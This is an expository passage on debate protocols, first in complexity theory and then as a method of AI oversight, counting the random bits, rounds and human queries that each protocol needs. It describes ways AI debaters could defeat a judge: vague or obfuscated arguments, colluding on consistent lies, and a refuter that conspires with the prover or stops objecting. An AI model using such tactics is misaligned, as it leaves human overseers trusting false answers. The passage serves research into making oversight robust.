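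2. The verifier checks the report for its own head. If the report is false, it rejects the whole claim, even if the refuter has conceded.
3. If the report is correct and the refuter has conceded, the prover wins the round.
4. Otherwise the verifier carries out the prover's move at a "there exists" step and the refuter's move at a "for all" step. It rejects the claim if the prover's move breaks the rules. If the refuter's move does, it counts as a concession.

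The prover also wins the round if the simulated automaton accepts, and the verifier rejects the claim if the automaton rejects. The verifier accepts the claim only if the prover wins all *m* rounds.

If the claim is true, the prover follows its winning strategy and reports every symbol correctly. Each round then ends with the automaton accepting or with a concession, so the verifier always accepts, whatever the refuter does.

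For a false claim, the refuter makes "for all" choices that lead to rejection, and concedes as soon as the prover misreports any head. A round without a lie ends in rejection, so the prover must lie in every round to avoid it. Until the first lie, the debate goes the same way whichever head the verifier is following, so the prover's choice of what to lie about cannot depend on the secret head. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least that of the head it is least likely to pick. If it misses the lie, the refuter's concession ends the round and the next one begins with fresh coins.

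Repetition therefore works for strong error as well. Every round against this refuter eventually ends, and each one reduces the prover's chance of surviving by a constant factor.

### How many coins it takes

The verifier uses log<sub>2</sub>(2*k*) coins per round, rounded up, to choose among the 2*k* heads. By dividing and keeping the remainder, it gives each head more than half its fair share of the probability, that is, more than 1/(4*k*). For a strong error of at most ε, the number of rounds *m* is the smallest whole number for which

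(1 − 1/(4*k*))<sup>*m*</sup> ≤ ε

With *k* = 2 and an error of 1 percent, each round multiplies the bound by 7/8, so the general formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coins. But two coins can select each of four heads with equal probability, so the verifier catches a lie with probability at least 1/4 in each round, and 17 rounds with 34 coins are enough. The table compares the general formula with the exact probabilities at the same error.

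| Heads, including the timer | Coins per round | Rounds and coins by the formula | Rounds and coins by exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17 rounds, 17 coins | 7 rounds, 7 coins |
| 4 | 2 | 35 rounds, 70 coins | 17 rounds, 34 coins |
| 6 | 3 | 53 rounds, 159 coins | 35 rounds, 105 coins |
| 8 | 3 | 72 rounds, 216 coins | 35 rounds, 105 coins |
| 16 | 4 | 146 rounds, 584 coins | 72 rounds, 288 coins |

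None of these numbers depends on the length of the input, but the debate gets longer as the input does. For an automaton with ten states and *k* = 2, the timer allows at least ten million steps per round on an input of 1,000 symbols.

A debate needs far fewer coins than a single prover. For a problem that a linear-time automaton with four heads can solve, the single-prover method takes 23,560 coins for a strong error of 1 percent and about 1.3 billion for one in a million. With a refuter and eight heads, the debate takes 105 and 312. If the automaton makes no "for all" choices, as in problems from NL, the refuter only has to concede at the right moment. The debate also covers every problem in NL, whereas the single-prover method is known to work only for those that a linear-time automaton can solve.

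### Debates with hidden messages

Gezer's proof does not extend to debates in which the refuter hides messages. The hidden "for all" choices move the heads, so the prover no longer knows where they are, and the refuter has to report the symbols instead. The verifier now accepts the claim if it catches the refuter lying, so the risk of an endless run shifts to true claims. A dishonest refuter may lie without being caught, and an honest prover cannot detect the lie, so the prover does not know when to concede. The refuter knows it has lied but cannot be relied on to admit it. Gezer leaves open whether some other reason for conceding could work.

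The fixed-coin protocol by Demirci and colleagues accepts some claims at random to make up for this. With four heads, it accepts a true claim with probability at least 17/32 and a false one with probability at most 3/8.

With unlimited coins, the verifier can make the error as small as desired for all of PSPACE and EXPTIME. The prover again writes out snapshots of a computation, and the refuter secretly marks position *i* in one snapshot and position *j* in the next, claiming that the two snapshots do not fit together there. The comparison is valid only if *i* = *j*, but the snapshots may be much longer than *n*, and a verifier with constant memory cannot count that far to check.

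Instead, it compares the two positions by tossing coins. In one version, it tosses a first set of 40*i* + 10 coins, a second set of 40*j* + 10 and a control set of 20(*i* + *j*), and records only whether each set has contained a tail. If the first or second set is all heads, it accepts the prover's claim. If only the control set is all heads, it compares the marked symbols and bases its decision on the result. Otherwise, it ignores the objection and continues reading.

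Suppose the refuter marks position 10 both times. The first two sets have 410 coins each and the control set has 400, so the control set is 1,024 times as likely to be all heads as either of the others. If the refuter cheats by marking positions 10 and 11, the first two sets have 410 and 450 coins and the control set has 420. Now the first set is 1,024 times as likely to be all heads as the control set, so the refuter will probably lose.

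The verifier has to read about 10<sup>120</sup> objections before it is likely to decide, because the chance that 400 coins all come up heads is 1 in 2<sup>400</sup>. The fixed-coin protocol takes far less work but is barely better than guessing. No known protocol for hidden messages combines a fixed number of coins with a small strong error.

### What the concession assumes about the refuter

In a complete-information debate, the refuter must track all the heads to notice the first lie in each round. It must also find the right "for all" choices. Gezer puts no limit on the refuter's computing power, but polynomial time is enough for any fixed automaton, though the polynomial may be large. This is because there are only polynomially many configurations, and the refuter can work backwards from those that reject.

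The method also needs a refuter that prefers a real chance of rejection in the next round to a debate that never ends. If the refuter only cares that the verifier does not accept, it has no reason to concede after an undetected lie, because an endless debate is as good for it as a rejection.

If the refuter overlooks a lie, the round may go on forever. If it concedes before the prover has lied, it wastes a check. With four heads and 17 rounds, a refuter that wastes ten checks this way leaves seven, which raises the bound on the error from below 1 percent to about 13 percent.

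If neither player follows its prescribed strategy, the verifier may run forever, because the prover can lie and the refuter can decline to concede. Gezer asks whether a verifier can keep the chance of an endless run small for every pair of players, or even stop every run within a time limit that depends only on the input's length. This question matters only for verifiers with constant memory, since a verifier with logarithmic memory can count its steps.

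In this protocol, a refuter that secretly works for the prover can concede every round at the first step, before the prover has had to lie about anything. The verifier then accepts the false claim with certainty, however many coins it tosses.

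## Debate as a method of AI oversight and where its coins go, 2018 to 2025

Gezer's verifier tosses coins because it has almost no memory. A human judge of a debate between two AI systems can remember far more and can read a short debate in full, so in most of the debates that researchers designed for AI oversight between 2018 and 2025, the judge tosses no coins. Coins are needed again when human answers vary, and then it is mostly the debaters who toss them.

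*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave more information that was both true and useful. One side's gain is the other's loss, so both can improve by playing against each other. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate each time.

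The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim by proving that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which the correct answer wins if both sides play perfectly. The debaters play a game in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The judge reads every move and applies the rules, so it needs no coins.

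In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. In that version, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. The liar did much better when it could change its answer during the debate.

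### Finding one wrong step by halving

A debate can be short even if the full argument is exponentially long. Suppose the prover claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The refuter asks for the count in each half. The prover says four for 1 to 8, which is true, and three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. The refuter picks the second half, and the prover has to divide its claim again. It might say one for 9 to 12 and two for 13 to 16, then one for 13 and 14 and one for 15 and 16, and finally that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and test whether 15 is prime.

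This debate took four rounds, and one about all numbers up to 2<sup>60</sup> would take 60. The same method works for a long computation if the prover states what is in the machine's memory at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, one of the two halves must contain an error.

For a log of about a million steps, the refuter makes 20 choices that identify a wrong step. These choices replace the 20 coin flips that a random spot check would use to pick a step.

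The refuter, however, has to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so their theorem covers cases where finding the wrong half takes exponential time. The judge also has to be able to read the memory contents at the halfway point.

### Questioning copies of a debater

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people about physics puzzles, in which the lying side often avoided refutation by being vague. In one debate, a liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. The displacement does not increase if the term also includes the air. The liar used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and the honest debater had too little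 space to explain the switch.

Their remedy is *cross-examination*. A debater may question copies of its opponent restored to an earlier point in the debate. A copy has no record of what happened after that point, so it cannot adapt its answer to the current attack. Consistent answers work like a certificate that the opponent committed to at that earlier point. The questioner can show the judge any contradiction between the copies' answers.

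In the simplest use of cross-examination, one side writes out its whole argument and the other points to one error, so the argument can be much longer than the judge could read. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time.

The judge still tosses no coins, but the debaters may. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a model may answer the same question differently. Barnes and colleagues let a debater put the same question to copies of its opponent about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. If each copy has at least an even chance of contradicting what the opponent now says, the chance that none of ten copies does so is at most 1 in 1,024.

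Random answers can also make training harder. A debater may need answers that its opponent can't predict but that are the same across all its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors in teams of two, where partners can't secretly agree on a move but lose if their moves differ. The copies share no secret coins, so the game may have no equilibrium for training to reach.

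### Human judgment as an oracle

Most theorems about proofs concern claims with an exact definition, but a debate about a contract may depend on whether a careful reader would find a passage misleading, which nobody can write as a formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore model human judgment as an oracle that answers any party's question with a yes or no in one step. The debaters' questions stand for predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

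An oracle makes the judge's coins much less useful in sum-check, which ends by evaluating a polynomial at a random point, such as *x* = 10. A person can say whether a passage is misleading, but the same question has no answer when a 10 replaces one of its yes-or-no inputs. Extending the oracle to a polynomial could define an answer, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on the oracle's answers to every possible question, of which there are 1,048,576 if questions are 20 bits long. The judge can still toss coins to pick the point, but it cannot check the last claim without asking the oracle nearly all of those questions.

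Encoded certificates have a similar weakness. The prover can change one human answer, compute everything after it correctly, and encode the result perfectly. Tests of the encoding then find nothing wrong, because the only error is that one answer disagrees with the oracle. If the certificate relies on a million human answers and the prover falsifies only the one the judge is least likely to check, a judge that asks ten questions catches it with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Fingerprinting still works because it compares two texts and doesn't need the oracle.

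These failures extend beyond particular methods. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that for almost every oracle, some problem solvable with polynomial memory and access to that oracle has no single-prover interactive proof. The PCP theorem also fails in general when computations can consult an oracle.

Debate researchers therefore look for results that *relativize*, meaning that they hold whatever the oracle answers. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativizes because the judge can consult the oracle when applying the rules of the game. This requirement is only a rule of thumb. If a program such as a proof checker does the judging, its code is available, so sum-check and encoded certificates can work again.

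### Debates in which honesty is affordable

Debate is of little use as a training method if the honest side needs exponential time to win. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side needs little more time than the computation being debated takes, while its opponent may use any amount. The judge needs far less time than either debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. One of their protocols uses halving. For a computation of *T* steps with *S* bits of memory, it takes order log *T* rounds, and the judge spends time of order *S* log *T*. The other uses cross-examination and works as follows:

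1. The prover writes out all *T* steps.
2. The refuter repeats the computation, finds a wrong step, and gives its position and the positions of the earlier bits that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those bits and checks the step, asking a person at most one question.

If each question has *l* bits, the judge's time is of order *l* log *T*. Neither protocol uses coins. An honest side always wins, so there is no error to reduce by repetition. The prover may also begin by proposing a solution, such as a research plan, and then defend a computation that checks it. The judge's work stays about the same.

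### When human answers vary

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw, and one person may answer differently on different days. The oracle then answers yes to each question with some probability, and the log records one random answer each time. This gives the prover a new way to cheat. If a computation includes 100 questions for the oracle and opinion is evenly divided on each, the prover can write down 100 yeses, though this would happen by chance only once in 2<sup>100</sup> runs. The refuter cannot point to a false answer, because each yes is plausible.

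Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018. Fixing all the random choices as part of the question would make the computation deterministic, but they doubted that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting debate, and they left the problem open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it for many computations by having the two debaters produce the randomness together. For each step, they do the following:

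1. The prover states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that it depends on.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Cross-examination ensures that neither number depends on the other.
3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. The refuter may stop the debate and object to the stated probability.

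If the prover states 0.75 and the two sides choose 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47. Dropping the 1 leaves 0.47, which is below 0.75, so the bit is 1. A dishonest debater cannot bias the result as long as the other side chooses its number uniformly at random and neither sees the other's number first. If the prover saw the refuter's 0.85 before choosing, it could pick 0.95 instead of 0.62, which would give 0.80 and change the bit to 0.

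If the refuter objects to a probability the prover has stated, the judge puts the question to people many times, and the prover wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to that probability. In an example about caffeine studies, the prover says that a rater would see a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4, and human raters settle the matter if the refuter disagrees. If the refuter never objects, the judge reads the final bit.

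The judge's work depends on *K*, a measure of how sensitive the computation is to small changes in human opinion. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final yes shifts by less than *K* points. *K* is about 1 for a computation that outputs the answer to one randomly chosen question, but it can be about 1,000 for one that outputs yes only if 1,000 answers in a row are yes.

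To settle an objection, the judge asks 192*d*<sup>2</sup> × ln 100 questions, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. That is about 19.9 million questions even when *K* = 1. The number does not grow with the length of the log, but for a log of a million steps, asking people about every step would take about a twentieth as many questions. Because the number of questions grows as *K*<sup>2</sup>, the method saves human effort on long logs only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*, where *T* is the length of the log.

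Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't count the coins, but the number can be worked out from their protocol. For *K* = 1, the proof still holds if an honest prover's probabilities are off by up to 1/1,200. Rounding them to 16 binary places changes them by at most 1/131,072, so 16 coins are enough for each random number. Each step then takes 32 coins, 16 from each side, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 32 million for a million steps. The judge tosses none of these coins. In a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with the proof checker Lean, the random numbers come from an outside source instead, which would need only 16 coins per step.

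The debaters need even more randomness to estimate the probabilities. For a log of a million steps, an honest debater in the proof estimates each probability from about 80 million simulated human answers. An AI system that can state accurate probabilities directly would not need these samples.

The judge's questions also involve chance, but in the model each human answer is a new random draw that uses no coins. If each answer requires picking one of 1,024 raters at random, the judge uses ten coins per question and about 199 million to settle an objection. The judge accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, so reducing the error to 1 percent takes a majority vote over about 130 debates.

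### When human answers are wrong

Asking more people averages out random variation but not a mistake that most of them share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to allow for such mistakes if people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, even if nobody knows which. The refuter may replace human answers with its own on up to a fraction ε of questions. A true claim then wins only if it has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

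A frozen copy of the refuter decides which answers to replace, so the refuter cannot change its criteria during the debate. The judge uses coins to choose random questions and tests the copy on them to make sure it does not reject too many answers. Irving does not say how many coins this takes, but a standard sampling calculation gives an estimate. The judge needs about 3,100 questions to tell a rejection rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent with 99 percent reliability. Choosing them from a list of about a million takes about 62,000 coins, however long the debate is.

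In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers, and worried that the refuter could use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the claim. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which Irving did not consider a very good option. The debaters may also steer towards strange questions that people get wrong much more often than usual. In that case, a small ε on ordinary questions guarantees little.

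### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same model, considers AI systems that solve problems in far fewer steps than they would need to explain them. If a system takes 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. In a *recursive* debate, the prover writes out its own 1,000 steps, the refuter picks one, and the prover explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the post points out that this works only if the refuter can tell which step to pick.

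Barnes and colleagues had already run a debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes knew that one answer would allow a perpetual motion machine. The argument for that answer used a standard principle about the pressure of flowing water, and Barnes was fairly sure it was wrong but could not find the flaw. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*.

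Suppose, for example, that a prover claims a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. Both sides can quickly show that the number is not prime, but the test they use does not reveal its factors. The prover divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To refute this, the other side has to identify an interval that does, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one with an ordinary computer.

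A refuter that can detect an error but not locate it has to guess where it is. With four subclaims at each of ten levels, guessing takes 20 coins and is no better than a spot check by the judge.

One idea is for the refuter to give the prover a similar problem whose answer the refuter secretly knows. The refuter picks two primes at random, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the prover which interval contains a factor. If the copy claims to know, the refuter can probably prove it wrong. The prover must not be able to tell the test from a real question. Choosing two 1,000-bit primes takes a minimum of nearly 2,000 coins. The idea does not work in general, because for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, nobody knows how to generate a typical puzzle together with its solution.

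### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the second debater to find the error. This debater, the *estimator*, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to show where those estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no to the question, and the estimator states a probability of yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its answer.
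2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then supports its claim with *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and a second random draw picks one combination.
4. The judge works out whether the main claim would be true under that combination, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named and loses if it is in the other direction.
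5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim. At the lowest level, a human answer to one question takes the place of the draw.

Suppose a prover hides one false subclaim among *q* so well that neither side can find it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/*q* probability of being false. The prover has to pick one, which will probably be true, so the estimate for it is off by only 1/*q*. If the prover hides the error again, the next estimate is off by only about 1/*q*<sup>2</sup>, so the prover gains very little. In general, an estimator with enough computing power can choose probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average.

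But an honest prover can also lose if its argument depends on every subclaim being exactly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a step has four true subclaims. If the conclusion needs at least three of them, it is wrong only when two fail together, so ρ is 2, and if it needs all four, ρ is 4. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next, so an estimator that gives a false answer at the top level cannot gain reward by spreading the error over the levels below.

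The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition given here. Stability protects only honest provers. An estimator with enough computing power can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without stability.

The random draws have to come from a source that both debaters trust, because a prover that could influence a draw would make it go in the direction it had named. A debate with *d* levels needs *d* + 1 draws, one at the start and one for each level above the human answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not say how many coins these take, but the theorem's error terms give an estimate. With four subclaims per step and ten levels, there are about a million possible human questions. If ρ = 2 and training should leave the prover wrong on less than 5 percent of questions, rounding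 the estimator's probabilities to 27 binary places is accurate enough. Each draw then takes 27 coins, and the 11 draws take 297. For a billion possible questions, there are 15 levels, and 16 draws of 32 coins take 512. The total grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of possible questions.

The judge could avoid even these coins, which affect only the rewards, by calculating the average reward exactly. The estimator has stated the probability of every combination, and four subclaims give only 16 combinations. The method would still need coins if the estimator were a language model that produced sample answers instead of a full list of probabilities. Drawing each training question at random also takes 20 coins if the list has about a million questions.

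The table compares the protocols for computations with about a million steps or possible human questions. It leaves out the coins for choosing questions and raters, and for the debaters' own estimates.

| Protocol | Coins from the judge or a trusted source | Coins from the debaters | Questions the judge asks people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | None | None | At most 1 |
| Pointing at one step, fixed human answers | None | None | At most 1 |
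| Pointing at one step, varying human answers, *K* = 1 | None | 32 million | 19.9 million after an objection |
| Prover-estimator, ρ = 2 | 297, or none with exact averages | None | 1 |

The single human question in the last row requires a lot of computation. Ignoring constant factors, under the theorem the estimator may use about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for each bit of the question, although the full argument has only about a million parts. The estimator's work grows as ρ<sup>2*d*</sup> and the full argument as *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, so the method is more efficient for large problems only if ρ<sup>2</sup> is smaller than *q*. Training also has to detect a difference in average reward of about 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful signal after on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates, or about a thousand here, but measuring such a small difference precisely could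 take millions.

### The case for assuming an honest debater

All these theorems compare an honest strategy with a dishonest one, but none guarantees that either AI system will be honest. Barnes and colleagues still tell the judge to assume that one debater never lies, so one clear lie is enough to lose the debate. They defend this as a way of setting incentives. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is to be honest, regardless of how the judge would decide between two liars.

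This defence is sound for perfect players, but training has to find the honest strategy first. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives two dishonest systems no reason to become slightly more honest. Irving and colleagues warned that two systems that have learned to be honest could forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one of them could start lying again and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

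The honest side also has to be strong enough. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both sides so that they are equally capable. They also suggest letting each side see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. Equal ability does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both sides can recognize that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Two copies of a model may also overlook the same error. Prover-estimator debate handles the obfuscated arguments problem when arguments are stable, but it still needs an estimator that tries to win.

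These remedies also do not prevent collusion. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Opposed rewards remove the incentive for such an agreement within a single debate, but they do not guarantee that a trained system will care only about that reward. If the refuter stays silent or points to a correct step, a judge that uses no random bits accepts the false claim every time. A random spot check would almost never catch a single false step in a long log.

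Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running doubly-efficient debates without a human judge once the models are trained, and trusting the prover's answer unless the refuter objects. A refuter that had stopped looking for errors would then let every false answer through.

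## Counting what the judge must read in a debate, 2026

A judge that uses no random bits can settle any claim in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows as log *n*, if one of the two debaters is honest and able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, and showed that random bits would reduce the number of bits read by at most a constant factor. But random bits are useful when the debater refuting a false argument cannot find the mistake in it.

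The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits that a coinless judge has to read, in the worst case, to name the right winner whenever one side plays perfectly. The count includes bits of both the input and the debate. The judge can read any position and can choose each one based on the bits it has already read. Both debaters know the input and have unlimited computing power, and the debate can be any length.

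### Reading an address instead of tossing coins

Take the claim that a circuit of logic gates outputs yes on a given input. Each gate computes one bit from two others, which may come from the input or from earlier gates. The debate uses cross-examination:

1. The prover writes down the value of every gate.
2. The refuter writes down the number of one gate.
3. The judge reads that number, the value the prover gave for the gate, and the two bits that feed into it.
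4. The judge rejects the claim if the value does not follow from the two bits, or if the gate is the output gate and its value is no. Otherwise it accepts.

If the claim is true, an honest prover writes the correct values, and the refuter has nothing to point to. If the claim is false, either some gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or every gate's value does and the output gate has the value no. The refuter wins by pointing to the incorrect gate in the first case and the output gate in the second.

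For a circuit of 2<sup>20</sup> gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number and 3 bits to check the gate, 23 in all, and tosses no coin. In general, a circuit of *s* gates requires at most

log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3

queries, with the logarithm rounded up. A random spot check would toss 20 coins to choose a gate, and here the judge reads a 20-bit address instead. Software can follow the address, so a person would only have to look at the last three bits.

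A different game, based on work by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson, suits circuits with few layers. The players walk backwards from the output gate. At an OR gate, the prover names an input whose value is yes, and at an AND gate, the refuter names one whose value is no. The judge reads all the moves and the single input bit where the walk ends, so the number of queries is at most the circuit's depth plus one. To check whether a text of 2<sup>20</sup> bits contains a 1, the judge reads 21 bits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, however, this game takes up to 1,001 queries, while cross-examination takes 23.

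### From circuits to PSPACE

Cross-examination can also spare a judge from reading a whole debate. The debaters first hold the original debate. The prover then writes out every step of the original judge's computation as a circuit of *m* gates, and the refuter points to one gate. The new judge makes at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 queries. Every claim in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, so *m* is polynomial in *n* and the number of queries is of order log *n*.

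For an input of *n* = 1,000,000 bits, the judge needs around 20 queries if the judging circuit is about as large as the input. If the circuit has *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, the bound is 63 queries, which is still very few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is, but this is accurate only for the smaller circuit.

The problems that need only order log *n* queries are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. The ending "/poly" means that the machine also receives *advice*, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Debate query complexity allows a different judge for every input length, and no single program has to produce all these judges. Some problems that no computer can solve therefore need no queries. For example, if the answer depends only on the input's length, but in a way that no program can compute,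 the judge for each length can have the right answer built in.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that PSPACE/poly contains every problem that a debate can decide with order log *n* queries by writing the judge as a table. A judge that reads at most *a* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits can receive at most *n*<sup>*a*</sup> different series of answers. The table lists which position the judge reads next after each series, and what it decides at the end. The table has polynomial length, so it can serve as advice. The debate might be extremely long, but the players can skip any round that the judge never reads. An honest player imagines some message from the opponent in that round and continues.

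Most yes-or-no problems are not in this class. A counting argument shows that for nearly all functions of 1,000 bits, the judge has to make at least 990 queries, so debate saves it at most 10 queries compared with reading the whole input.

### Why the judge must read about log *n* bits

Some problems depend on every bit of the input, meaning that for each position there is an input whose answer changes when that bit changes. One example is whether a text contains an odd number of ones. A judge with no random bits must be able to reach all *n* positions, and *q* queries can reach at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1, so it needs more than log<sub>2</sub> *n* queries. For 2<sup>20</sup> bits the minimum is 21 queries, the same number that the search for a 1 takes.

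Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a randomised judge with error at most 1/3 needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 3 queries for these problems, however many coins it tosses. For 2<sup>20</sup> bits, that is at least 17 queries. The bound holds even though coins supply addresses that the judge does not have to read.

The proof takes two inputs that differ only at position *i*, with the claim true for the first and false for the second, and constructs one transcript that fits both. The prover plays as an honest prover would on the first input, and the refuter plays as an honest refuter would on the second, each replying to what the other has written. If the real input is the first, the prover is honest and the refuter is lying, so the judge must accept. If it is the second, the roles are reversed and the judge must reject. Because the transcript is the same in both cases, the judge can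 tell them apart only by reading bit *i* of the input.

For any fixed outcome of the coins, a judge that makes fewer than log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 3 queries can reach fewer than *n*/8 positions. For at least 7/8 of the positions *i*, it never reads bit *i*, so it gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong on one of them. Averaged over all the pairs, it is wrong at least 7/16 of the time. This holds for every outcome of the coins, so on some input the judge errs with probability at least 7/16, which is more than 1/3.

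### Older debates with a constant number of reads

This lower bound is compatible with the 1995 theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues because the two results are about different quantities. They seem to conflict because the verifier in the 1995 theorem flips on the order of log *n* coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate.

| Model | What counts as a query | Judge's coins | Queries for PSPACE |
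|---|---|---|---|
| Debates of 1995 | Bits of the debate | Order log *n* | Constant |
| Debates of 2026, coinless judge | Bits of the debate and the input | None | Order log *n* |
| Debates of 2026, randomised judge | Bits of the debate and the input | No limit | Order log *n* |

In the older model, the verifier can read the whole input without using any queries. To find out whether 2<sup>20</sup> bits contain an odd number of ones, it can ignore the debate and count them itself, which takes zero queries by the older count and more than a million by the newer one. For harder problems, the verifier compares the debate with the input using a code that spreads errors, and computing a single bit of the encoded input can require reading half of the original bits.

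The two results differ because of the free reading of the input, not because they define a randomised judge differently. In 1995, the verifier had to name the right winner with high probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a rule that uses no coins and assigns a winner to every combination of input and transcript. Their randomised judge must reproduce this rule's verdict with probability at least 2/3 whenever at least one side has played honestly. The older verifiers also meet this condition once they repeat their check to reduce the error. They toss their coins after the debate ends, so the input and transcript determine which winner they would name most often, and that choice serves as the coinless rule.

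The newer count is more useful when the input is hundreds of pages of company records, and the older one when a short question leads to a long debate. If a trusted party had encoded the records beforehand, any two inputs would differ in many places, and the argument that relies on two inputs differing in a single bit would no longer apply.

### How many coins a randomised judge can use

In 1991 Ilan Newman proved a theorem about communicating parties that implies a limit on how many coins are useful in this model. Once the coins are fixed, the judge is a *decision tree*, a plan that specifies which bit to read next based on the bits already read. Let *N* be the combined length of the input and the transcript, so there are at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of the two.

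We draw 12*N* decision trees at random, each with fresh coin flips. For any one combination in which a side has played honestly, each tree gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3, so the chance that half or more of the trees are wrong is less than 1 in 2<sup>*N*</sup>. These chances add up to less than 1 over all the combinations, so there must be a list of 12*N* trees whose majority is right for every combination.

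A somewhat longer list can replace the judge's supply of coins. With 128*N* trees, the same calculation gives a list in which fewer than 2/5 of the trees are wrong for any combination. The judge picks one tree from this list at random, which takes

log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 7

coins, rounded up, and raises the error from 1/3 to at most 2/5. If the input and the transcript have 2<sup>20</sup> bits each, 28 coins are enough, even if the judge originally tossed a billion. Longer lists bring the error as close to 1/3 as desired for a few more coins.

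In this model, the judge therefore always has enough coins if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the total length. This is order log *n* coins for debates of polynomial length, but it can be polynomial in *n* for exponentially long debates. As with the lists of coin strings for a single prover, the debaters are allowed to know the list but not which entry the judge picks. The argument proves only that a good list exists, so someone still has to find one and give it to the judge as advice.

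Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and remove the coins. The prover writes out the output of every tree on the list of 12*N* and the computation of their majority, and the refuter points to one wrong gate. If the randomised judge made *q* queries, the coinless one makes fewer than *q* + log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 10. In the example with 2<sup>20</sup> bits each, the coinless judge reads at most 50 bits, where the randomised judge read 20. The prover has to write about 79 trillion more bits, or ten terabytes, so tossing the 28 coins would take far less work.

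### What the new circuit bound changes

Because small circuits lead to debates with few queries, a problem that needs many queries must also need large circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if some problem in NP needed log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 queries, its circuits would have at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound they knew for such a problem was about 5*n*, from a 2002 paper by Kazuo Iwama and Hiroki Morizumi, so they expected even slightly better lower bounds on queries to be hard to prove.

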